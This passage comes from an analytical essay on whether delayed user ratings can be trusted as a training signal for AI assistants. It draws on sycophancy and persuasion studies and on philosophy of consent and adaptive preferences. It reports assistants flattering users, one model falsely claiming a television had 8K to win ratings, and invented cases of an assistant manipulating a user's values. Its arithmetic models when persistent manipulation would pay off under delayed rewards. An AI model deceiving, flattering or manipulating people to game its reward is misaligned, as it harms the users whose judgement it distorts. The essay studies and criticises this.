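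The study also cannot show how the same users would have rated a better answer. People who talk about their relationships may give more thumbs-up ratings than people who want their code fixed, whatever the assistant says. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, which makes subject matter a less likely explanation. Users who rate answers may also be unusually pleased or annoyed.

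The classifiers also make mistakes. On 350 test judgements about potential harm, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same severity as a human labeller 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. The researchers checked the classifiers for actual harm on only a handful of examples. They had no confirmed example of distorted value judgements, and their classifier found no such cases in the December sample. The low approval rate that the study reports for such cases in the rated sample therefore deserves very little weight.

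Even judging a claim false depends on a transcript that gives one side of the story. A classifier can recognise that a claim about secret messages in the news is unfounded, but neither it nor Claude could determine whether a particular husband is cruel.

Training on thumbs-up clicks would probably encourage such conversations if users approve of them, but the effect also depends on what else goes into the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgement and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the reward model scored highest made such takeovers neither much more nor much less common. The broader training had apparently offset some of the effect of user approval, but it did not make the reward model select against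 takeovers.

### Experiments with sycophantic assistants

Controlled experiments can provide the comparison missing from the Claude data. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied people discussing interpersonal conflicts. In one of their analyses, sycophancy raised people's belief that they were in the right by about 2.1 points on the study's scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 1.4 points. It also raised their rating of the response's quality by 0.6 points, their likelihood of returning to the assistant by 0.8 points, and their trust in it.

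The same flattery changed people's judgement of a conflict and won their approval. Together, these effects would make a delayed rating misleading if both lasted, but the study doesn't establish that they do. People also reported only what they intended to do, and someone who feels unwilling to apologise one evening may still apologise the following week.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared objective, unmodified, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic versions of an assistant. On average, people rated the objective version 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic version 4.47. The unmodified version did not differ significantly from either sycophantic version on respect, satisfaction or trust. An ordinary assistant may therefore already get about as much approval as flattery can produce, and making it more objective could lower its immediate ratings.

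People changed their numerical opinions in about 37 per cent of the discussions, which lasted three or four exchanges on average. The odds that people became less confident in their opinions were also about five times as high with the objective version as with the unmodified one, although the overall test of this effect narrowly missed significance after correction. Losing some confidence is often the right response to a good counterargument, and people might rate it more highly later than they do immediately.

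Some users notice flattery on their own. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines comments in which some ChatGPT users describe its agreement as manipulation. Some have stopped chatting with it and use it only for practical tasks. These users would probably give low ratings if asked later, which fits the case for delayed ratings. But people write such comments because they have noticed something, so the comments can't show how many others have not. One user, who wrote "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it," suggests that people may come to accept flattery even after noticing it.

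### Loyalty without endorsement

Loneliness can also keep people coming back to an assistant, whether or not the assistant is good for them. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users treated Claude as a romantic partner. They wrote documents to preserve its personality between conversations, gave it a birthday, and grieved when a conversation ended. If asked six weeks later whether the relationship was good for them, many would presumably say yes. They could give that same answer whether Claude had comforted them when nobody else would or had made other people seem less worth the effort.

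Evidence beyond users' own judgement would help show whether talking to an AI benefits them. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with an AI, by Kirk and colleagues (2025) and Luettgau and colleagues (2025), and neither found a clear long-term benefit to psychological or social well-being. These are average results, so some people may still benefit a great deal, but they are a reason not to treat users' devotion to an AI as proof that it is good for them.

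Some loyal users don't endorse their own use. In another group of conversations, people said that Claude was their only or main emotional outlet, and some used it for up to eight hours a day. About half of them described this as a problem but kept using Claude.

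## Does waiting before asking make the rating trustworthy?

Waiting helps most when an assistant has misled someone about a fact they later get to check. In the best experiment on this, ratings became much more accurate once people learned how their decision had turned out. But the experiment gave people new information without changing what they wanted, so it is weak evidence about users whose preferences an assistant has changed.

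### Rating the outcome instead of the forecast

Someone who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice affects that prediction. An assistant can therefore raise its rating by making people too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), which shows raters an outcome before they judge the conversation. A language model invents the outcome, so nobody has to wait for a real one or suffer the consequences of bad advice.

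The method compares two ways of valuing a conversation:

- foresight value = the average of *U*(*s*, *z*; θ), where *s* comes from the user's beliefs
- hindsight value = the average of *U*(*s*, *z*; θ), where *s* comes from a world model

Here *s* is the state of the world when the conversation ends, *z* is the user's state of mind at that point, and *U* is how well things are expected to go for the user from then on. θ covers only the user's preferences, whereas in the dynamic-reward model it stood for the whole cognitive state. The world model is a language model that predicts what happens next.

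Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and an assistant has made them 95 per cent sure that a cheap set has it. If a set with 8K is worth +1 to them and a set without it is worth −1, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9. A world model without access to the conversation might give the set a 20 per cent chance of having 8K, which makes the hindsight value −0.6. The assistant can raise the foresight value by persuading the customer, but this doesn't change the hindsight value. That is true even if the world model is often wrong, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

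Liang and colleagues also prove that seeing more of the outcome brings a rater closer to the verdict they would give if they could see all of it. They assume a rater who makes random errors but is otherwise sensible, and who gives each later step slightly less weight, by a factor γ. If the rater sees *N* steps of the outcome, the unseen remainder can change a comparison by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

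If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, this limit is 9 when the rater sees nothing of what follows, about 3.1 when they see 10 steps, and less than 0.05 when they see 50.

The team tested the method on three kinds of advice: what to buy, where to eat and which online course to take. In each task, the assistant could see three options with their prices and eight features, such as a television's resolution or a restaurant's gluten-free menu. The customer had one absolute requirement and had to ask about it. Llama-3.1-70B, a fairly large language model, played the customers and also served as the world model. Each customer talked to the assistants of two competing shops, chose an option or left, and then said which service it preferred. In the hindsight condition, the customer learned whether its purchase met the requirement before stating a preference. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000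 such comparisons per task and trained two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on them.

A score called true utility measures how well customers really did. Leaving without buying scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

In the shopping task, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings reached a satisfaction score of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a true utility of −0.71. At least 71 per cent of its customers must therefore have bought something without the feature they needed, yet nearly all of them rated the service highly. When the model was trained on ratings given with hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own small model replaced the large one as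 the world model. Training for the restaurant and course tasks produced the same pattern.

In one example from the transcripts, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two of the three sets had it, at $1,438 and $1,860. The third cost $1,010, but its resolution wasn't stated. The assistant trained on immediate ratings recommended the third set and claimed that it had 8K, while the one trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

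Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online, and half shopped with each kind of assistant. Participants gave a rating after deciding. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the item, and a return counted as regret.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with hindsight |
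|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, although one was misleading them far more often. After they learned the outcome, the ratings differed by more than a point. This is good evidence that asking later gives developers useful information.

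### Fixed preferences and checkable facts

Both formulas above use the same θ. Liang and colleagues allow a conversation to change the user's beliefs, mood and attention, but they hold preferences fixed. The experiment also fixed preferences. The researchers told each participant what to require and scored the purchase by that requirement, so an assistant could gain nothing by persuading people that they didn't need 8K.

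A real assistant could change what a customer values. If it convinces him that resolution hardly matters and that a bargain is what counts, he will unpack a 4K TV six weeks later, see that it is 4K, and be pleased with what he saved. He then has all the facts, but he judges them by a standard the assistant gave him. Waiting lets him rate the outcome instead of a forecast without correcting that standard.

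The outcome was also clear-cut, since the researchers told participants whether their television had 8K. Half of the participants finished the study in under five minutes. The study therefore measured the effect of new information, and opinions had no time to settle or fade.

Advice about courses can be harder to judge. Whether a course ends with a certificate is as easy to check as resolution, but whether it was worth the money may depend on how the student interprets the following months. If the assistant has said that employers always reject beginners a few dozen times, the student may take 30 rejections as a sign that the plan is on track, much as Mara could explain away warm letters from her brother.

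People also encounter many claims that their own experience will never test. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain discussed government policy with an AI or a human who was trying to change their mind. The share of claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. Waiting another six weeks is unlikely to show someone that a statistic about immigration was false, whereas a buyer can learn the truth about a television by owning it.

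The conversations with Claude fit this distinction. Sharma and colleagues found regret among people who had sent messages Claude wrote, but most people who had acted on a delusion still believed it.

### The choice the user didn't make

Even with fixed preferences and checkable facts, users see only the results of the choice they made. In a failure reported by Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and an assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although the $770 model did too. The customer bought the more expensive one and would have found on delivery that its racks were adjustable. The purchase scores 0.81 instead of 1 on the study's own measure, but nothing the customer learns from owning the dishwasher would reveal that shortfall.

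Liang and colleagues could fix this in a simulation by telling the customer about every option, an approach they call oracle hindsight. Nobody has that information about their own life. Mara knows what June is like without her brother, but not what it would have been like if she had phoned him in April.

Waiting much longer does not necessarily help. McCord (1978), in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*, traced over 500 men, half of whom had been randomly assigned as boys to a delinquency-prevention programme lasting about five years. Thirty years after it ended, the treated men's own evaluations suggested that it had helped them, but comparison with the other half suggested that it had done harm in crime, disease, death, occupational status and job satisfaction. The men were in their mid-40s on average, according to Northeastern University, so they had had plenty of time to reflect.

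This is not a case of manipulation. The men may have been right that they enjoyed the programme or that particular people in it were kind, but none of them could know how his life would have gone without it. McCord could detect the harm because she had a control group, which no individual user has.

### Which influence survives the wait

Waiting does weaken some influence that new facts would not weaken, because people drift back to their earlier views. As Bob's case showed, this favors methods of influence whose effects last. How much it favors them depends on the length of the delay and how fast people drift back, as another invented example shows.

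Suppose that manipulation earns +100 from a user who is still under its influence when the rating is due, and −100 from one who has recovered. Leaving the user alone earns 0. If a share *q* of those influenced stay influenced from each week to the next, then *q*^*d* of them are left after *d* weeks, and the average late reward is

100*q*^*d* − 100(1 − *q*^*d*) = 100(2*q*^*d* − 1).

Manipulation is advantageous as long as *q*^*d* is more than one half. The table shows the average reward for three kinds of manipulation that differ only in how well they last.

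| Delay before the rating | 70% stay influenced each week | 90% stay influenced each week | 98% stay influenced each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 weeks | −2 | 62 | 92 |
| 6 weeks | −76 | 6 | 77 |
| 12 weeks | −97 | −44 | 57 |
| 26 weeks | −100 | −87 | 18 |
| 52 weeks | −100 | −99 | −30 |

With a six-week wait before users give their rating, the manipulation that fades fastest substantially lowers the assistant's reward, while the most persistent kind still keeps over three-quarters of the reward it earned at first. The wait would have to be about eight months before the most persistent kind stopped benefiting the assistant.

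Measurements of real persuasion are less alarming than the right-hand column. Hackenburg's team asked people about the same policies again five to ten months after the conversation, usually about ten, and 2,782 answered. Immediately after the conversation, the AI had moved agreement by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. By the follow-up, 1.9 points remained, or about 14 per cent of the original effect, though the true share could be from 3 to 26 per cent. The human persuaders, who included champion debaters and professional canvassers, had moved people by 7.3 points at first, but their effect was no longer detectable by the follow-up.

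In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about two-fifths of the effect remained after a month. If the same share of influence faded every week, *q* would be about 0.8 and almost nothing would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found about a seventh. The two experiments used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that influence fades quickly at first and then much more slowly. If so, the formula overstates how much a long delay helps, because influence that survives the first month or two tends to last.

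These averages also don't show how the remaining shift is spread across people. If 40 per cent of a shift remains, everyone may have kept 40 per cent of it, or 40 per cent of people may have kept all of it. In the first case, many users might have moved back far enough to change their rating. In the second, a sizeable group would still approve as strongly as on the first evening.

Changes in how people see themselves may last better, though the evidence is thin. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 people, reflective conversations with an AI raised participants' intellectual humility by 0.187 points relative to the control group. The difference was still 0.187 two weeks later, but the margin of error is wide enough that nearly half of the effect could have faded. Two weeks is also too short to separate the last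 two columns of the table with any confidence.

### Talking to the assistant in the meantime

In these experiments, people had one or a few conversations with the persuader, then went months without it. People who use an assistant every day never get such a break. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that the practical effect of persuasive AI may depend on how often people talk to it.

In the invented example, 30 per cent of the users influenced by the fastest-fading manipulation recover each week. Suppose that further conversations influence 40 per cent of the recovered users again each week. The influenced share then settles at four-sevenths, or 57 per cent, instead of shrinking towards zero. The average late reward is about +14, whether the survey arrives after six weeks or after a year. Without the further conversations, it was −76 at six weeks.

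In general, no delay is long enough if the share of recovered users whom the assistant influences again each week is larger than the share of influenced users who recover. The assistant can do this without trying. If it remembers earlier conversations, it might greet Mara as someone who has learned to trust her own judgement, or ask how she is coping without her brother, and each remark would reinforce the view it gave her in April.

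A company could survey only users who had stayed away for several weeks, but they would be an unrepresentative sample. Many will have left because they were dissatisfied, and the most attached users would never receive the survey.

### The price of a longer delay

A year looks better than six weeks in the table, but developers have practical reasons to prefer a shorter wait. One is that learning stalls while they wait. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, describe this problem at Spotify, which wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later. A podcast released last week has no two-month record, so a system that waits for one can't learn anything about new shows. Developers who replaced an assistant's model every few months would have a similar problem, because a rating given after half a year would apply to a version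 nobody uses any more.

Spotify's solution was to predict the 60-day result from what listeners had done so far and to update the prediction as more days came in. In a live test, this worked better than a recommender that did not use this early information. An assistant's developers could likewise estimate the six-week rating from a user's first few days. But because the estimate targets the late rating, it would include any approval the assistant creates by changing people. Zhang and colleagues also train their predictor on complete records of older shows. A predictor trained on older conversations could badly misjudge a new way of influencing people, because the records would contain no examples of how users later rated it.

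Late results are also a poor way to compare individual replies. When Zhu and colleagues had their mental-health chatbot choose among four candidate replies by the predicted chance that the user would return within days, the candidates' scores barely differed. This raised predicted retention in simulated conversations by 0.78 percentage points, compared with 1.54 for the mixture of signals that the company later deployed. The mixture worked because most of its signals, such as an insight or a complaint in the user's next messages, come soon after a reply. In a test on real users, with about 6,700 in each group, it raised the share who came back after a week by 2.6 percentage points. But one of those early signals was agreement, which had done nearly as well alone. Developers who add early signals so that a model can learn a late goal can therefore bring back the flattery that the late goal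 was supposed to remove.

Waiting also makes a conversation's effects harder to detect, because they shrink over time while the other influences on a user's life do not. If answers vary as much after ten months as on the first day, detecting a shift of 1.9 points takes about 46 times as many people as detecting one of 12.9, because the number needed grows with the square of the ratio. Fewer people also answer after a wait. Of the roughly 4,000 participants whom Hackenburg's team recontacted about policy, nearly a third did not respond, even though they regularly take paid surveys. Users of an ordinary product would probably respond much less often. Hackenburg and colleagues found similar response rates among those who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a person, which made their comparison more trustworthy, but a company surveying its own customers would not have that assurance.

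### Would training find the lasting kind?

Delayed ratings could still improve assistants, because training may produce honest help long before it produces manipulation that lasts. Flattery is easy to learn, since a model produces it constantly and users reward it immediately. Lasting influence seems rarer. In Hackenburg's study, human persuaders as a group had no detectable effect after ten months, even though the debaters among them had years of experience, paid preparation and prizes of up to £1,000. When Liang and colleagues switched from immediate ratings to hindsight ratings, their small models mostly began telling customers the truth instead of inventing a subtler deception, because the truth was the easiest way to get a good rating.

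The assistant can also earn the same reward by helping honestly. In the invented example, manipulation was compared only with doing nothing, so at six weeks it earned more if at least 90 per cent of users stayed influenced each week. If honest help reliably earns 50 points at six weeks, manipulation earns more only if over 95 per cent stay influenced each week. This higher threshold protects people like Tom, whom the assistant can help a lot. It protects people less when an honest assistant can offer little, as with a bereavement or a quarrel that neither side will end, and people may be easiest to influence in those conversations.

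The effects of honest help can also fade. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a dialogue with an AI tutor at first corrected students' false beliefs better than a textbook did, but much of that advantage was gone by two months. Both groups still did better than a control group. Delaying the rating may therefore reduce the reward for help that improves understanding, as well as the reward for manipulation. This is less of a problem for help that has a lasting practical result, such as a suitable television or a doctor's appointment.

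How well the reply holds up depends on whether the reward model can distinguish lasting manipulation from the ordinary kind. Suppose that in 900 of every 1,000 manipulative conversations, 70 per cent of the users who are still manipulated remain so each week. In another 90 conversations the figure is 90 per cent, and in the last 10 it is 98 per cent. At six weeks, about 163 of the 1,000 users still approve. A reward model that can't distinguish between these conversations will score them all at about −67 and discourage them all, including the 10 that would have earned a positive score on their own. One that can recognise those 10 will score them at +77 and encourage more of them.

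Training with simulated users has already produced an assistant that could pick out the few people who would reward harmful advice, so telling the cases apart may not be very hard when ratings are immediate and plentiful. Six-week ratings would be few and noisy, and Zhu's experience suggests that they would barely distinguish one reply from another. They would therefore be a poor guide to good advice, but the assistant would also have a harder time learning from them which manipulation lasts. Collecting more late ratings and building more accurate reward models would make the ratings more useful but weaken this accidental protection.

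## When does later approval justify the influence that produced it?

Mara would say yes even in a perfectly run survey, but someone would still have to decide whether her answer makes the assistant's influence on her acceptable. The same question comes up about parents, doctors and governments, and philosophers and economists have argued about it for decades.

The case for accepting her answer is that people are usually the best judges of what is good for them, and someone looking back knows more than they did beforehand because they have lived with the result. So if the earlier and later judgments conflict, the later one should decide.

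The first premise is a good reason to ask Mara rather than her mother or the company. But it gives no reason to prefer her opinion in June to her opinion in April, when she valued her brother, because both opinions are hers.

The premise about knowledge fits Tom well, because in June he knows what sober evenings are like, which he could only guess at before. Mara has learned what life is like without her brother, but she may also remember fewer of his kindnesses than she did in April. If the assistant has changed what she values, knowing more won't settle which values she should judge by.

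### Consent after the fact

*Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) gave the first detailed defence of the idea of later approval. Carter defines paternalism as coercive interference with someone mainly for the sake of their own welfare, and she sought to justify it by the person's actual consent, which can come afterwards. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) summarises her condition as follows: the person must either agree beforehand or, afterwards, agree explicitly or be disposed to agree when asked or when given a relevant piece of information. John Stuart Mill's example of a man stepping onto an unsafe bridge meets this condition. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may grab him, and he will agree as soon as he hears about the bridge.

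Van De Veer found it mysterious that consent could work backwards. If someone has a right to be left alone until he gives it up, giving it up on Friday can't mean he lacked it on Monday. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or be compensated, and that people can take that attitude before or after the event.

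Chwang distinguishes being glad that something happened from being grateful to the person who did it. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knew that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You can be glad it happened and still make him pay for the bag. A delayed rating usually measures gladness. Mara could say the conversations were good for her, but if she knew how the assistant had chosen its questions, she might still think it should never have steered her like that. A developer who treats her yes as permission confuses the two attitudes.

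The problem is harder when the interference itself produces the consent. A mad scientist could brainwash people into approving of what he did to them. Chwang answers that the scientist could also brainwash them into agreeing beforehand, and nobody concludes from this that prior consent is worthless. Consent counts when it comes from the person's own reasoning, which brainwashing bypasses.

Ordinary upbringing shows how hard it is to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence. Parents restrict their children and also teach them the values by which they later approve of the restrictions, and parents in a cult do the same. Chwang thinks the difference lies in how the approval was caused. On his defence, later consent justifies the influence only if it came about in a legitimate way, and he leaves open which ways are legitimate. Mara's case falls between upbringing and brainwashing, because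 she did reason, but from memories the assistant had selected.

People can also change their minds again. Chwang discusses the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff's question about someone who becomes grateful for an interference and later regrets it. Mara might approve in June and be appalled in December. Her latest opinion isn't always reliable, since she may be drunk when she gives it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg suggests trusting the most voluntary decision, but that requires a way to tell how voluntary each one was.

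An assistant trained on delayed ratings also has a different incentive from Carter's paternalist. The officer at the bridge acts to save a man's life and expects him to agree, whereas the assistant's training rewards the agreement itself. Chwang allows that a person may sometimes act on a reasonable expectation of consent, since the other person could die before giving it. A reward model might predict Mara's consent very accurately, but only because the conversation was about to produce it.

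Later approval may not be necessary either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers a version of the bridge case in which the man condemns the rescue. It argues that the rescue was still justified, as long as the rescuer didn't know the man would object, and that only further interference would be wrong. If Tom relapsed and cursed the assistant, that alone wouldn't show that helping him had been wrong.

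### Better off by whose judgement?

Economists face the same problem with nudges, which steer people by how a choice is presented while leaving them free to choose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, say nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, tries to work out what that standard means when a nudge changes the judgement.

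Later approval often doesn't justify the influence that produced it. One standard is whether the person welcomes the influence beforehand as well as afterwards. Luke wants to take his heart medication but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. Joan, a student, drinks more than she would like, and cuts back after learning that four out of five students at her university drink twice a month or less. Both meet the standard. Tom's case is like Joan's, so his approval raises no difficulty by this standard.

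Such people may be common. In Sunstein's informal survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent agreed that they had some issue of self-control. Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, replies that this is very easy to agree with, because it covers any issue, large or small. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a button to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900.

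In Sunstein's hard cases, the nudge creates the approval. A doctor tells his patient Thomas how much he stands to lose without an operation, and Thomas agrees to have it. If the doctor had instead stressed what Thomas could lose by having the operation, Thomas would have refused. Sunstein assumes that Thomas is content either way. The same could be true of Mara. If the assistant had asked only about her brother's kindnesses, she might have phoned him in April and been just as glad in June. Her approval would then be no evidence of which conversation was better for her.

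Sunstein admits that his standard can't be used to choose between the two worlds. For that, he would turn to direct evidence of people's welfare, or to what well-informed people choose when they have to decide actively. He still thinks the standard is useful because it excludes nudges that people end up disliking. A delayed rating can likewise exclude AI influence that people end up disliking.

Sugden thinks there is a more basic problem. If a person's judgement depends on the context in which they make it, nobody can use that judgement to decide which context to put them in. Thomas might also change his mind after hearing the doctor, if he reads a website with the opposite emphasis shortly before the operation and wishes he had decided otherwise. Economists sometimes appeal to latent preferences, meaning what somebody would want if they were free of error and bias, but Sugden sees no psychological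 grounds for believing that people have them.

If he is right, Mara's judgment in June is not neutral. She answers the survey while believing the story the assistant told her, and she might answer differently at her mother's birthday party. Tom's wish to drink less turns up in many contexts, which is some evidence that it is really his. But stability is generally weak evidence, because persistent manipulation can also produce stable wishes.

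### Wanting what is left

Sunstein is uncomfortable that a nudge could pass his standard by changing what people want. He recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother, and points to the work of the philosopher Jon Elster. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that shifts to fit what a person can get. He dislikes the grapes because he can't reach them, so his dislike is no evidence that they are sour.

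Mara's verdict may be partly of this kind. She has lost her brother, and the loss hurts less if she believes he wasn't worth keeping. The assistant could have led her to that belief without arguing for it, just by helping to bring about the loss.

Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational. A runner with a ruined knee who takes up swimming and comes to prefer it is not being irrational. Bruckner would separate good adaptations from bad ones by the person's own appraisal of the preference. That test supports Tom's preference for quieter evenings, which he developed because he can no longer spend them in bars. It is less useful for Mara, because the assistant also changed how she appraises herself.

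### Being glad of it

*"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) shows that later approval can be entirely reasonable and still be a bad reason for the choice that led to it. People often decide by imagining how they will feel afterwards. This can be sound reasoning, as when Harman stays in to work on a paper because she expects to be glad tomorrow that she did. But suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is considering having a baby, and knows that if she does, she will love the child and be glad that he exists. Harman thinks she should still wait until she is older.

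The girl's later gladness wouldn't be a mistake. As a mother, she could admit that waiting would have been better in many ways and still reasonably be glad she had her son. Her love for him makes her gladness reasonable, but she doesn't have that reason at fourteen, when she makes the choice and he doesn't yet exist.

If the girl has a child now, she will be glad of it later, but if she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. This undermines the principle that people should adopt now any preference they can expect to hold reasonably later, as long as they won't be worse placed to judge by then, because the principle would support whichever choice she had settled on.

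Comparing how glad someone would be after each choice doesn't show which choice is better. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. She would be intensely glad of the child if she had it, but only mildly glad of her decision if she didn't, because people feel less strongly about a prudent choice than about a child they love. A reward model trained on ratings of gladness from 1 to 10 would therefore give having the child a higher score.

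According to Harman, the argument "I'll be glad I did it" works when the person will be glad because things went well. It fails when the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, comes from attachment to someone, or comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Mara's gladness rests on misleading evidence if the assistant left her with a one-sided view of her brother. If her values have changed, she may also find it hard to identify with the Mara who would have phoned him.

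Tom might find it just as hard to identify with the Tom who kept drinking, so his gladness is weaker evidence than it seems. The help he got was good, but the case for it rests mainly on other facts, such as what he wanted in April and what alcohol was doing to him.

Later approval is weaker evidence that a conversation helped the user when harmed users are also likely to approve. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a conversation is equally likely to have helped or harmed the user, and 90 per cent of helped users later approve of it. If the harm came from flattery that most people see through, perhaps 20 per cent of harmed users approve, and approval raises the chance that the conversation helped from 50 to 82 per cent. If the harm came from persistent manipulation, perhaps 85 per cent of harmed users approve, and approval raises the chance only to 51 per cent.

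Collecting more answers doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that a woman can decide whether to become a mother by asking mothers, but considers the objection that parents may be unreliable witnesses because they are thinking of how glad they are that their children exist. Even a thousand delayed ratings from users who cut off a relative might be unreliable in the same way.

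A drawback of her argument is that it requires a way to judge which choice was better without relying on how the person feels about it afterwards. That judgment is easy to make for a fourteen-year-old but much harder in a family quarrel, and people might reasonably object to a technology company claiming to know which choice is better.

### Weighing one self against another

One could combine the earlier and later verdicts instead of choosing between them. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that people whose values will change should give some weight to what their past, present and future selves value, and choose the option with the highest weighted total.

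Suppose that, compared with no conversation at all, April's Mara scores the outcome at −100 and June's Mara scores it at +60. If April's verdict gets weight *w* and June's gets the rest, the total is

−100*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 60 − 160*w*.

Her conversation counts as worthwhile if the weight *w* is below 0.375. If Tom's two scores are +40 and +80, his counts as worthwhile at any weight. This matches the common intuition that his case is easy and hers is difficult.

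But if the assistant had made Mara more enthusiastic, so that she scored the outcome at +200 in June, the conversation would be worthwhile for any *w* below two-thirds. Influence can thus raise the total used to judge it. One could give less weight to a self that manipulation produced, but that requires knowing which changes were manipulation. Pettigrew's theory is also about people who weigh their own possible future selves when making choices, not about a company whose product is rewarded for creating those selves.

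Carroll and colleagues consider a much stricter rule, under which a system may influence someone only if every version of that person it could bring about would score the result at least as highly as being left alone. Mara as she was in April would reject her conversations. Tom's conversations pass if only his April and June selves count, but the Tom who is in a bar at eleven at night would reject them. Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings the rule permits only inaction.

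### Four tests

All these positions need an account of how the approval came about. Nora Ammann, whose work Carroll and colleagues cite, calls this the problem of legitimate value change. People's values should be able to change, so an assistant that prevented this would do harm, but some ways of changing them are illegitimate. Four tests might help distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

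Mara's and Tom's cases are both fairly clear. Lena's is one in which the earlier self was wrong. In April, she asks an assistant how to stop annoying her husband. It asks who controls the money and whether she can see her friends. It explains how controlling relationships tend to work, mentions reasons why hers might not be one, and suggests that she talk to a friend and a helpline. A few weeks later she leaves him. By June she is glad she continued the chat, although she would have closed it in April if she had known she would end up leaving him.

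| Test | Mara | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the earlier self have agreed? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the approval survive full disclosure of how the change was made? | Uncertain | Probably | Probably |
| Did the process leave the person able to question it? | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Would good information alone have produced the change? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |

One test is whether the person would have agreed to the influence beforehand. Applying it would have protected Mara, but it would also have kept Lena with her husband. People can wrongly refuse a change because they lack the understanding it would give them. They can also wrongly accept one, for instance by asking for help with a break-up on the worst night of a marriage. The result also depends on how the influence is described. In April, Mara would have agreed to "help me understand my brother" and refused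 "help me stop speaking to my brother", though both describe the conversations she had.

Carter's condition already suggests testing approval under full disclosure, since it counts what people would say once they had a relevant piece of information. Suppose Mara learns that the assistant asked only for bad memories, and that its training favoured such questions because users who got them tended to approve later. She may feel tricked and withdraw her approval, which would be strong evidence against the conversations.

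If she doesn't withdraw her approval, we can conclude much less. She may say that the assistant asked questions she had been too loyal to ask. But someone whose values have changed may also judge the method by her new values, just as a convert may be grateful for the pressure that converted her. Disclosure can also undo a sound change. If Tom learns that his encouragement came from a system rewarded for his approval, he may feel foolish and start drinking again, even though all the advice was good. Sugden's point applies here too, because whoever writes the disclosure chooses what to emphasize.

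Another test is whether the person can still question the influence. This is the test closest to Chwang's idea that legitimate influence goes through a person's reasoning. Tom has a doctor who can contradict the assistant, and he can notice whether his evenings are better. Lena has a friend and a helpline. Mara has stopped speaking to the person best placed to correct her and has learned to distrust his warmth, and doubting any of it would make her feel blind again.

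But the ability to reconsider comes in degrees, and people sometimes have good reason to reduce it. Tom may do better if he stops reopening the question every evening, and he might ask the assistant to help him stop. A person can also be fully able to question a belief but never be prompted to, as with the people who came to believe that egg salad had once made them ill.

One test is whether good information alone would have led to the same choice. If Mara would not have cut off her brother after hearing a fair account of him, with his kindnesses and slights in proportion and no praise for seeing clearly, then the steering changed her decision. If she would have cut him off anyway, the conversation passes the test even though it manipulated her, because the test compares outcomes and ignores how the assistant produced them.

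Tom's conversations also fail the test. He already knew that he drank too much, but he needed a plan and some encouragement. Much of the help that friends, teachers and therapists give is of this kind. It is also unclear what good information alone would be. Thomas's two doctors could give him the same facts, and his decision would still depend on which ones they stressed.

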